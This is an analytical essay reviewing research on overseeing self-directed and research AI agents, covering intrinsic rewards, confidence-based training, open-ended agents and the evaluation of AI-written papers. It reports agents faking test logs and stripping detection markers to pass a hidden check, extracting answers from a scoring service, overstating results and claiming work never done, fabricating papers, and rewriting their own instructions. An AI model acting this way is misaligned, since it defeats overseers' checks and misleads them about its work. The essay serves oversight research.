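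Rewarding an agent for learning progress makes its exploration less wasteful, but it doesn't make its discoveries more relevant to the supervisor. Suppose the online shop releases such an agent into a test copy of its systems. The agent could earn a steady reward by learning how the refund software handles strange orders, which might be useful, or by learning to predict the staff's passwords. In both cases, the reward would depend on how fast the agent's predictions improved. This reward is dense and hard to inflate with noise, but the supervisor can't tell from it which of the two the agent has been learning.

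Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, explains why intrinsic rewards are hard to judge. A reward for an assigned task measures how far a robot has achieved its user's goals, while an intrinsic reward measures a change in the robot's own knowledge or skill, which may become useful only much later. In a two-phase test that Baldassarre describes, a simulated robot arm first plays with objects without any goal, then has to arrange them in ways that the testers specify. The second phase gives a supervisor a conventional measure of success, but that measure doesn't show whether the robot behaved acceptably in the first phase.

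### Rewarding a language model's confidence

Language models can also generate their own rewards. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems without using the correct answers. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a model for being confident about each word it writes.

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the confidence at that position is

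−(1/V) × [log(Vp₁) + log(Vp₂) + … + log(Vp_V)]

The reward is the average confidence over the whole response. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a confidence of 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. These values are the same whether the favoured token is right or wrong.

Even so, the method worked well. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 54.4% of a set of test problems before training with Intuitor and 61.2% afterwards. A copy trained on the correct answers solved 63.6%. On a programming benchmark that neither copy had trained on, the copy trained with Intuitor scored 15.3% and the copy trained on correct answers scored 8.5%. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so rewarding confidence can favour good reasoning.

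The researchers also tried measuring confidence with a fixed copy of the original model. After about 100 training steps, the model being trained learned to end its response with a second, already solved problem, and the fixed copy was very confident about this extra text. Responses suddenly became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in their runs when the model being trained measured its own confidence.

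### Three ways that confidence rewards fail

Longer experiments were less encouraging. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., March 2026) compared five intrinsic rewards, including Intuitor's, by training the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematical problems. Correct answers were used only to monitor progress. In an initial experiment, a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts initially did as well as one trained on correct answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. When the researchers tuned all five methods, nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable one collapsed after around 1,000 steps.

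Rewarding the majority answer shows why. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, and a round of training multiplies its weight by w, the new share is

p′ = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

If p is 40% and w is 2, the share rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Real training steps are less regular, but they also raise the share, even if the majority answer is wrong. He et al. call this sharpening. In a related experiment, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding confidence, and the correctness of its preferred answer changed in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already had.

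The five rewards did not all fail in the same way:

| Reward | What went wrong | What a supervisor without answers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short | Average length falls |
| Low uncertainty, measured in two ways | Responses filled up with repetition | The same phrases recur while uncertainty falls |
| Agreement with the majority, or Intuitor's confidence measure | Accuracy declined gradually | Agreement or confidence rises, and responses may look normal |

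Multiplying token probabilities to calculate the reward favors short responses, because each added token usually lowers the product. If a model gives each token a probability of 90%, a 10-token response has a probability of about 35% and a 100-token response about 0.003%, so leaving out the reasoning raises the reward. The uncertainty rewards lead to repetition because they average over all tokens. A model can lower its average uncertainty by adding predictable text, and text it has just written is very easy to predict.

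A supervisor could detect both failures without knowing any answers, by tracking response length and counting repeated phrases. Reading a few responses would also be enough.

Gradual decline is much harder to notice. Growing agreement doesn't prove something is wrong, since a model that is learning well also becomes more consistent. The supervisor needs independent evidence of correctness, even if it covers only a small sample. For example, the developers could pay an expert to solve 200 of the problems, then test the model on those problems regularly. If accuracy were around 60%, the margin of error on each test would be about seven percentage points, so a large decline would show but a slow one could go unnoticed for a while.

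He and colleagues also propose using the time until collapse to predict how well a model will respond to ordinary training. They say this measure needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the model's rewards match those the correct answers would give, so a supervisor would need the answers to identify it. With some of the rewards, a supervisor might be able to use a sudden change in length instead, but not with the two that decline gradually.

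Training on very few problems avoided the collapse. The model stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. In one run, the majority answer was wrong for almost all of the 32 training problems, but the model still improved on other tests. The researchers suspect that training on such a small set changes the model only locally. A supervisor could therefore use confidence rewards for brief training on a narrow topic with less risk, but this result comes from one small model.

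*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work that similarly concluded that rewards based only on a model's confidence can strengthen what it already knows but, unlike an outside check, can't supply new information. When He and colleagues trained models to combine given numbers to reach a target, a puzzle whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, the models judged their own solutions. Around step 200, they began to exploit their own judgement, but they then recovered and their true success rate kept rising. These puzzles are unusual because a model can check solutions reliably with simple arithmetic.

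### How an agent chooses and scores its own goals

All the models so far worked on problems that people had chosen. An autotelic agent also decides what to attempt. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair

g = (z, R)

where z is a description of the goal and R is a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. A robot might describe a goal as "the red block is at this point on the table" and score 1 if the block ends up within a centimetre of that point, and 0 otherwise.

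The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, selects a goal it can represent, tries to achieve it and scores the attempt. It then updates its policy and, in more advanced designs, its descriptions of goals, its scoring function and its method of selecting goals. Many agents also learn from a failed attempt by changing the goal afterwards. If an agent pushes a block to the wrong corner, it can treat the attempt as a successful example of moving a block to that corner. This is an efficient way to learn, but someone reading the training data would find successes that the agent never intended.

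Designers can leave more or less of this loop to the agent. The simplest autotelic agents only select goals from a list, and people write both the list and the scoring functions. A supervisor can read the list in advance and delete any unacceptable goals. If the agent invents its goals and learns how to score them, the supervisor has no such list to read. The agent might achieve a goal that nobody wants, or wrongly conclude that it has achieved a useful one, and it would give itself a high score in both cases.

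Colas and colleagues acknowledge that such agents are hard to evaluate because the range of possible behaviour soon becomes too large for the experimenter to handle. They suggest measuring how much of the environment an agent explores, or how well it performs on goals it has not practised. They would ultimately like people to interact with each agent to find out what it does well. These methods all measure skill, so an agent could do well on them even if it broke rules its designers cared about.

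### Language models that set themselves tasks

Language models made it easier to propose varied goals, because they can describe a goal in words. *Voyager* (2023) is an agent for the video game Minecraft, which has a huge range of possible activities and no fixed objective. A language model proposes one task after another, and the agent writes code to carry out each one. For the next attempt, the agent uses information from the game, error messages and the model's own assessment of whether the task succeeded. It saves the programs that the model assesses as successful and reuses them later.

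For many Minecraft tasks, a supervisor could compare the model's verdict with the state of the game. If the task was to make a pickaxe, the supervisor could check whether the agent has one. A task like building an attractive house has no such test. If the model wrongly judged that a program had succeeded, the faulty program would join the collection, and other programs might come to depend on it.

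Some training methods use one model to write problems and another to solve them. R-Zero, for example, gives the problem-writer the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident. This keeps the problems challenging but doesn't reward the problem-writer for making them worth solving. An ambiguous problem could also divide the solver's answers evenly, so the problem-writer might have an incentive to produce confusing questions, much as an agent rewarded for finding surprises can be drawn to a noisy screen.

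### The falsified test logs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite its own software. The agent read the logs of its past performance on a benchmark, proposed a new feature and wrote the code for it. The researchers tested each new version and, if it could still edit code, added it to an archive. From this archive they picked the agents that would produce the next versions, favouring those that scored well and had few descendants. After 80 rounds, performance had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on one benchmark and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another.

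The underlying language model never changed, and people chose the benchmarks and the rules of the archive. The system could still cheat, even though it chose only how to improve and not what counted as improvement.

Some agents faked test logs by writing text that looked like the output of a passing test run, although they had never run the tests. The researchers detected this with special markers in the record of tool use, which exposed passages where an agent had only imitated a tool. They then asked the system to fix the problem and hid the check's code from it. One agent removed the markers and got a high score on the check without fixing the problem.

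The agent could edit the evidence that the check relied on, so hiding the check was not enough. A supervisor should keep such records in software that the agent can't change. Zheng and colleagues also found the most useful evidence of hacking in such software. The archive helped because Zhang and colleagues could look at each agent's code and trace what it had altered.

### Agents left without a task

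The Darwin Gödel Machine had a benchmark to aim for. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, October 2026) studies what agents do without one. The researchers put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received the message "Begin", and software told it to continue whenever it stopped. The agents had no assigned task or reward, but a file described each one as curious and easily bored, which gave them some direction. The researchers ran five more agents without this file to test how much it mattered.

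Each run lasted 30 hours. The island and the agent's working context reset every hour, but the agent kept its written notes. The agents built towers, climbed hills, arranged cubes into pictures, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and tested how thrown objects moved. Some spent time doing nothing. The agents all started from the same position but went on to do different things. One drew a different figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours in a row and never climbed onto a raised platform.

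The researchers had a language model read the transcripts from 390 hours of activity and classify them using a fixed list of categories. They point out that the list limits how much variety this method can detect. A supervisor who relied on such a list could miss new kinds of behaviour, which most need attention in an agent without a task.

The agents' notes were more revealing. In later tests with assigned goals, agents with 30 hours of experience put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for new agents. Most of this learning must have been in the notes, because the underlying model had not changed. When the researchers deleted one agent's notes on how to make extra cubes, the number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two, while its results on three other tasks stayed the same. A supervisor could remove an unwanted skill in the same way if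 the skill is in the notes and the model can't easily rediscover it.

The notes also contained errors. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers once the researchers deleted this claim. Another agent attributed the ring's long flight to aerodynamics, which the simulation doesn't include. Agents rarely deleted anything, so a mistake could affect their behaviour for many hours. At least one agent corrected itself. After recording a "50-cycle juggling marathon", it checked the timing, concluded that most of the catches were not genuine and cancelled the record.

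Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher than one thrown from the ground. Cloos and colleagues built the simulator without knowing this was possible. The discovery did no harm because the island had nothing to damage, but anyone who had relied on blocks staying below a certain height would have been wrong.

The study provides much more evidence about how such agents learn than about how hard they are to supervise. Cloos and colleagues had complete recordings, kept the agents off the internet, gave them no rules to break, and did not ask anyone to look for misconduct in the transcripts. They still recommend extra monitoring and containment for agents with this much freedom, and warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions.

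### Why open-ended systems may be hard to control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) raised this concern in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, before language models were capable enough to test it. They asked whether people can control creative systems predictably without losing what makes them useful. A system that produces only what its designers expected is easy to approve but not very creative.

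*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer keeps finding its products both novel and learnable. Random noise doesn't qualify because, although it is unpredictable, there is nothing to learn from it. The paper treats solving the safety problems as a minimum requirement for any open-ended system, since people could not make good use of a system they could not understand or direct.

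Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, build on this definition. If an observer stops learning at time t, an open-ended system will always go on to produce something harder for that observer to predict. Approval may therefore expire. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that the observer expects at time t from a product A, and let ε be the most harm that the observer would accept. Approval fails over time if

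Rₜ(A₁) ≤ ε but Rₜ(A₂) > ε

where A₂ comes after A₁. For example, a supervisor might approve an agent after reading its first hundred experiments and never see the dangerous one that comes later.

The definition doesn't imply that this will happen. A product can be surprising and harmless, as AlphaGo's Move 37 was. Sheth and colleagues accept that a similar formula, about whether later products match human values, doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The definition is also somewhat reassuring, because "learnable" means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next. It therefore supports continuous supervision more than it supports the claim that supervision must fail.

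They also argue, correctly up to a point, that a fixed reward makes an agent more predictable, since the agent will probably do whatever scores well. But the designers of the boat-racing game knew exactly what the game rewarded and still didn't expect the boat to circle a lagoon.

Sheth and colleagues support their argument with incidents involving OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. In one, an agent was told to ask for confirmation before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the earlier conversation and dropped this instruction. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In another, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and nobody noticed the change for two weeks. These are individual reports, and the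 agent in the email case was still working on an assigned task. They show that an agent's instructions can change without anyone deciding to change them, which would matter even more if the agent also chose its goals.

### Supervising limits instead of goals

One reply to these arguments is that a supervisor doesn't always need to know an agent's goal. Suppose the shop lets an agent look for improvements overnight and pick its own projects. The developers could give it a copy of the website with invented customers, block all outgoing email, cap its spending at $50 and make its instructions impossible to edit. Software can enforce each of these limits whether the agent is redesigning the checkout or drawing pictures with product photos.

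There is some evidence that limits on agents are effective in assigned tasks. Li and Shi's penalties reduced violations without measuring progress towards the goal, and Roth and colleagues' software recorded access to a forbidden folder without interpreting the agent's reasons. Neither method depends on who chose the goal, so both should also work on agents that choose their own, but these experiments didn't test that.

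Limits have weaknesses too. Someone has to think of each limit, and in AM-Bench agents broke the unstated rule in every task they completed. A series of permitted actions can also add up to harm. For example, an agent allowed to read sales records and publish web pages could publish the records. Sheth and colleagues add that a constraint may stop working as the agent and its environment change. The mid-jump throw is a harmless example of an agent acquiring an ability its designers did not plan for.

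A limit is also safer where the agent can't lose or remove it. The OpenClaw agent lost a limit that existed only as text in its memory, and the Darwin Gödel Machine removed markers from code it could edit. A blocked network connection is safer than an instruction not to use the network, as long as the agent can't unblock it. Developers could require a person's approval for actions that software can't classify, such as publishing a page, but that would bring back the problem of people approving nearly everything.

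Limits can at best show that the agent did nothing forbidden. In the morning, the developers would still have to decide whether any of its projects belonged on the real website, and the agent's own score would not help them much. They could set aside a fixed amount of time for this review and discard whatever they didn't get to. That is reasonable for optional work, though it could waste most of what the agent produced.

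None of these studies measured whether self-chosen goals make misconduct harder to detect. The experiments on curiosity measured exploration, those on confidence measured accuracy, and the island study measured behaviour and learning. A direct test would let one group of agents choose their goals, then assign the same goals to a second group. Researchers could plant the same opportunities to break a rule in both groups' environments and give reviewers equal time with each set of records. They could also tell half of the reviewers each agent's goal, to separate the effect of the agent choosing the goal from the effect of the reviewer not knowing it.

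## Judging agents that do open-ended research

In open-ended research a person usually picks the question, so the supervisor knows what the agent is trying to find out. But nobody knows the answer yet, and no fixed test separates a good study from a bad one.

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to find out why customers abandon their baskets. The agent looks at 40 orders and blames high delivery prices. If the agent gives that number in its report, the developers can easily see that the evidence is thin. Now suppose the agent had plenty of data, ran 20 different analyses and reported only the one that pointed to delivery prices. That report could look excellent, and the developers would need the agent's records to find the fault.

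Most studies of research agents measure the quality of the research, which is a different matter from how hard it is to judge. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compare three ways of reaching a verdict: a fixed metric, blind peer review, and review by experts who have worked on the same question. Rubrics are a fourth, and each puts the supervisor's effort in a different place:

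| Method | Work before the agent starts | Work for each verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed metric | Build a test and keep its answers from the agent | A computer calculates the score | Agents can raise the score without solving the problem |
| Rubric | Experts write down what a good paper must contain | A model checks the paper, code and logs | It covers only what the experts thought to require |
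| Blind peer review | Little | Several reviewers spend a few hours each | Different reviewers reach different verdicts |
| Review by experts on the question | Find an unpublished study whose authors will help | Experts spend days on one paper | Few such experts exist, and they know that an agent wrote the paper |

### Turning a research problem into a score

Some open problems have a measurable goal even though nobody knows how to reach it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents one of these in 2026: how can a strong model learn from a weaker model whose judgements are often wrong? They scored each proposed method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

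PGR = (m − w) / (s − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, s is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and m is its accuracy after training with the new method. If w is 60% and s is 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents worked for a combined 800 hours and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

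The agents also gamed the metric. Some trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation, a method that partly rewards luck. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring service. An agent can do this by changing only one prediction. If the score rises, the new prediction is right. On a mathematics task, agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On a programming task, they sorted solutions by the model that had written them, or ran the code to see whether it worked.

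Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these hacks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on data from a different source didn't reliably expose the hacks, because some of them also worked on that data.

Testing a method on a new problem is a better check. The best method from the chat task also worked on mathematics and programming, but a second one carried over only to mathematics. The researchers then took a method that had earlier scored 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw a strong enough signal from the larger model, so the idea may still be sound.

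So the agents had found at least one method that was useful beyond the original task, but supervisors could conclude far less from the metric alone than a score of 0.97 suggested. People still had to look for hacks and repeat the tests elsewhere. This was manageable. The researchers report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this work to get harder if developers keep training agents only on outcomes.

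*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' strongest training methods significantly reduced the behaviours they targeted on public benchmarks. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world behaviour, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

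An independent score can also expose a misleading write-up. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch compared their inventions with a recent human method that the agents had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars of computing time.

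The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch could tell because it had measured the gains itself, but someone who had only the write-ups would have thought the work was much better than it was. The test is weaker evidence of how the two models compare, because it measured them against a single human method. Kirgis and colleagues also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may help explain its lower score.

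### Asking scientists what a good paper must contain

Many research questions have no number to improve. For example, a physicist may want to know where a theory stops working, and an agent given that question has to decide which experiments would show it. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) took 15 questions, some with such a number and some without, and made them easier to judge by asking scientists in advance what a successful paper would have to show.

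Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed one or more unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One wanted a method that reconstructs functions from fewer measurements. Another wanted to know how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. A language model turned the scientists' conditions into rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics. The agents saw all the conditions before they started and had no time limit.

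The rubrics cover three matters. Integrity means that the work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. Completeness means that the agent has supplied the required paper, code and records. Sufficiency means that the results meet the scientist's standard. For each matter, the score is

p = conditions passed / all conditions

and a paper is valid only if p is 1 for all three. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 was valid.

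That standard is severe, since one missing log file is enough to fail a paper. Lee and colleagues also counted papers that passed at least 90% of the conditions:

| Agent | Papers | Integrity: all / 90% | Completeness: all / 90% | Scientist's standard: all / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
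| Six others combined | 90 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |

Part of the failure was due to inadequate files or records, which affected 128 papers. But 83 also missed the scientific targets, and even under the looser rule, only 12 of the 135 came close to the scientists' standard.

The integrity failures matter most for oversight. In 90 papers, the method description didn't match the code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had never done. Someone reading only the paper could have missed all of these failures, and the grader needed the code and logs to find them.

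The agents spent 1,943 hours writing the papers, and GPT-6 Astra graded them in 63 hours, or about 28 minutes each. It judged every paper four times, and a condition counted as passed only if at least three of the four judgements agreed. The grader was the same model as the best-performing agent, so it may have favoured its own work, although it failed all 15 of its own papers. Because it rejected every paper, the results don't show how reliably this method would recognise a good one.

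Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts to find out what had gone wrong. In 58, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of function at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that looked for missing experiments by comparing the results with this faulty schedule. The program reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four of the planned ones had never run. A supervisor could have caught this by comparing the results with the original plan, as long as the agent couldn't rewrite that plan.

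For any given agent, papers that took longer were no more likely to meet the conditions, so a supervisor can't assume that an agent did better research when it worked all night than when it stopped after three hours.

### What acceptance by reviewers is worth

Blind peer review holds agents to the same standard as people because reviewers don't know who wrote a paper. Scientific conferences also already have a system for finding reviewers. But human reviewers often disagree about papers written by people.

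In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent some submissions to two separate committees to measure how often they disagreed. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees reached opposite verdicts on roughly one paper in four. A second round of reviewing would have rejected about half the papers the first accepted.

Those two figures are consistent. Suppose two committees each accept 250 of 1,000 papers, with 125 in common. Each accepts 125 papers that the other rejects, so they disagree on 250, a quarter of the total. Two committees that each accepted 250 papers at random would disagree on about 375. Reviewers therefore do much better than chance, but a single acceptance is still weak evidence about a paper.

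The best-known test of an agent by peer review used an easier venue, a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to the workshop. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

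One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short. The researchers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepts about 70% of submissions, and the main conference accepts 32%. The researchers' own reviewers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The team's earlier report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), says the system sometimes made citation mistakes, which did not prevent acceptance.

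This shows that an agent can write a paper that workshop reviewers will accept. It is much weaker evidence that the agent does so reliably, because people picked out the most promising results at every stage, checking whether the ideas suited the workshop, the code ran correctly and the papers had the right format. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this help, along with others, at a greater total cost. But a supervisor would then have to find the good papers among the rest.

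### Why the number of attempts matters

Yamada and colleagues disclosed that they had submitted three papers, all to one workshop. Other developers might report only their successes. If each paper has a chance q of acceptance and a developer submits n of them, the chance that at least one gets in is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits one will probably have it rejected, but a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, assuming independent decisions. An announced acceptance would look the same to the public in either case. Since agents can write papers cheaply, a single acceptance means little unless the developer also reports the number of rejections.

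The same problem can arise inside one study. Suppose delivery prices have no effect on whether the shop's customers abandon their baskets, and each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect. An agent that tries 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect. If the agent reports only an analysis that found an effect, even a careful reviewer may find nothing wrong with that analysis.

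Few developers of research agents publish enough for others to check their results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method of checking whether their findings were new. *ResearchGym* (2026) argues that developers' own studies and hand-picked examples have inflated impressions of what research agents can do.

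### Asking people who know the answer

Kirgis and colleagues avoided most of these problems with a method they call shadow evaluation. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave an agent the main question from each. The original authors then reviewed the paper the agent wrote as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

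The first question was whether developers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to build an alarm that warns when TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work without the correct answers.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in OpenClaw for six days with $3,000 in credits for using AI models, separate computing power for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers added the sixth day because the agents had reported that their papers were still not good enough. They also fixed a software bug and asked for clearer writing.

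Both papers received firm rejections:

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The agents had done the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature without help. Both reviewers thought the initial ideas resembled their own early approaches. Kirgis and colleagues traced the poor results to five failures:

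- The agents misjudged what counts as good evidence. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.
- They didn't solve problems creatively. When a reviewer criticised an experiment, they usually narrowed their claims or added caveats instead of designing a better one.
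- They didn't abandon failing projects. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, settled on a negative result and never changed course, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

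Several of these failures would be easy to spot without expertise. A program can count pages, measure the unspent budget and detect that an agent planned up to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Other faults were harder to see. The TabPFN reviewer recognised that the agent's supposedly new alarm closely matched two earlier methods, and noticed that the main text and an appendix described it differently. A reviewer from another field might have needed many hours to find them.

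The researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, to check whether the choice of model or software explained the results. This agent used real data that had changed over time, while Opus had relied mainly on artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left for larger experiments or writing. Its paper again had weak experiments and no new contribution.

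### A costly verdict, but not a doubtful one

The shadow evaluations are good evidence that these agents did poor research, but they don't show that the research was hard to judge. The experts were confident, and the agents' own AI reviewers identified many of the same faults. During the main runs, each agent could send its finished paper to a separate copy of the model that saw nothing else. Over 15 rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. Both it and the human expert pointed out that the personality agent had picked its traits by hand and that the agent's measure of success might be circular.

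The agents received accurate criticism but failed to use it. One reason may be that the AI reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The reviews were also too mild, mostly recommending a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool can't be trusted on its own.

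Each review required an expert with months of experience on the paper's exact question, and thorough reviews take days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. At that rate, a company whose agents wrote 100 papers a week would soon run out of qualified reviewers, even if every verdict were clear.

There were only two cases, so the results may not apply to other kinds of research. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. One wrote in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their choices. The researchers published the reviews so that others could check them, and also published the agent's records for the study that is now public.

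A more important limit for oversight is that both papers were clearly bad. The AI reviewers may have recognised the faults, or they may reject almost everything, and we can't tell which from two bad papers. The results also don't show whether experts would be as confident in judging an agent's paper that was nearly right.

The findings on honesty also need careful comparison because the studies used different standards. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by Opus 4.8, whereas all 15 of its papers failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results that made a conclusion more impressive, while *Into the Unknown* also counted careless mismatches between a paper and its code. The set-up may also have mattered. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent was told to double-check its assistants, and it caught five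 cases in which they had invented or misrepresented results. This suggests that checking intermediate work can keep some false claims out of the final paper.

### What AI reviewers catch and miss

Since experts are scarce, supervisors will probably rely on AI reviewers for much of the work. The best way to test a reviewer is to plant errors in a paper and count how many it finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers written by people. Some were false statements, and others were deletions of important information. These are some of the results:

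| Reviewer | Errors caught | Comments made | Comments per error caught | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 | $0.30 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | 5.4 | About $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 52 | 227 | 4.4 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 | $0.03 |

All the systems together caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times didn't help, but different models often found different errors, so a supervisor should combine several models.

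The low prices don't include the time it takes to read the comments. The best reviewer made about 51 comments per paper, of which about seven matched planted errors. Some of the other 44 or so may point to real faults in the original papers, and some may be wrong. Litvak did not measure how many were wrong, so someone would have to check them. The research agents had the same difficulty when they received serious criticisms mixed with trivial ones.

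The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they start, and a statement that the study reported every measure. Readers need this information to judge whether the researchers reported results selectively. An AI reviewer may therefore spot a wrong number in the shop's report on abandoned baskets but miss that the report leaves out how many analyses the agent ran.

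Research is even harder to judge when the agent is deliberately deceptive. *BadScientist* (2025) tested whether an agent could write convincing papers with fabricated results. AI reviewers accepted many of them, and often recommended acceptance even after raising concerns about integrity. Models asked to detect the fabrications did only slightly better than guessing. With one method, OpenAI's o3 caught 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 44.9% of the others. If one paper in ten were fabricated, only about a sixth of the papers it flagged would be fabricated. Newer models may do better.

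AI reviewers can also match people's overall accuracy but be worse at keeping out bad research. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer and compared its decisions with ICLR's in 2025. Averaged over accepted and rejected papers, its decisions matched the conference's 66% of the time, the same rate at which one NeurIPS committee's decisions matched another's. But the automated reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the NeurIPS committee accepted only 17% of those that the other committee had rejected.

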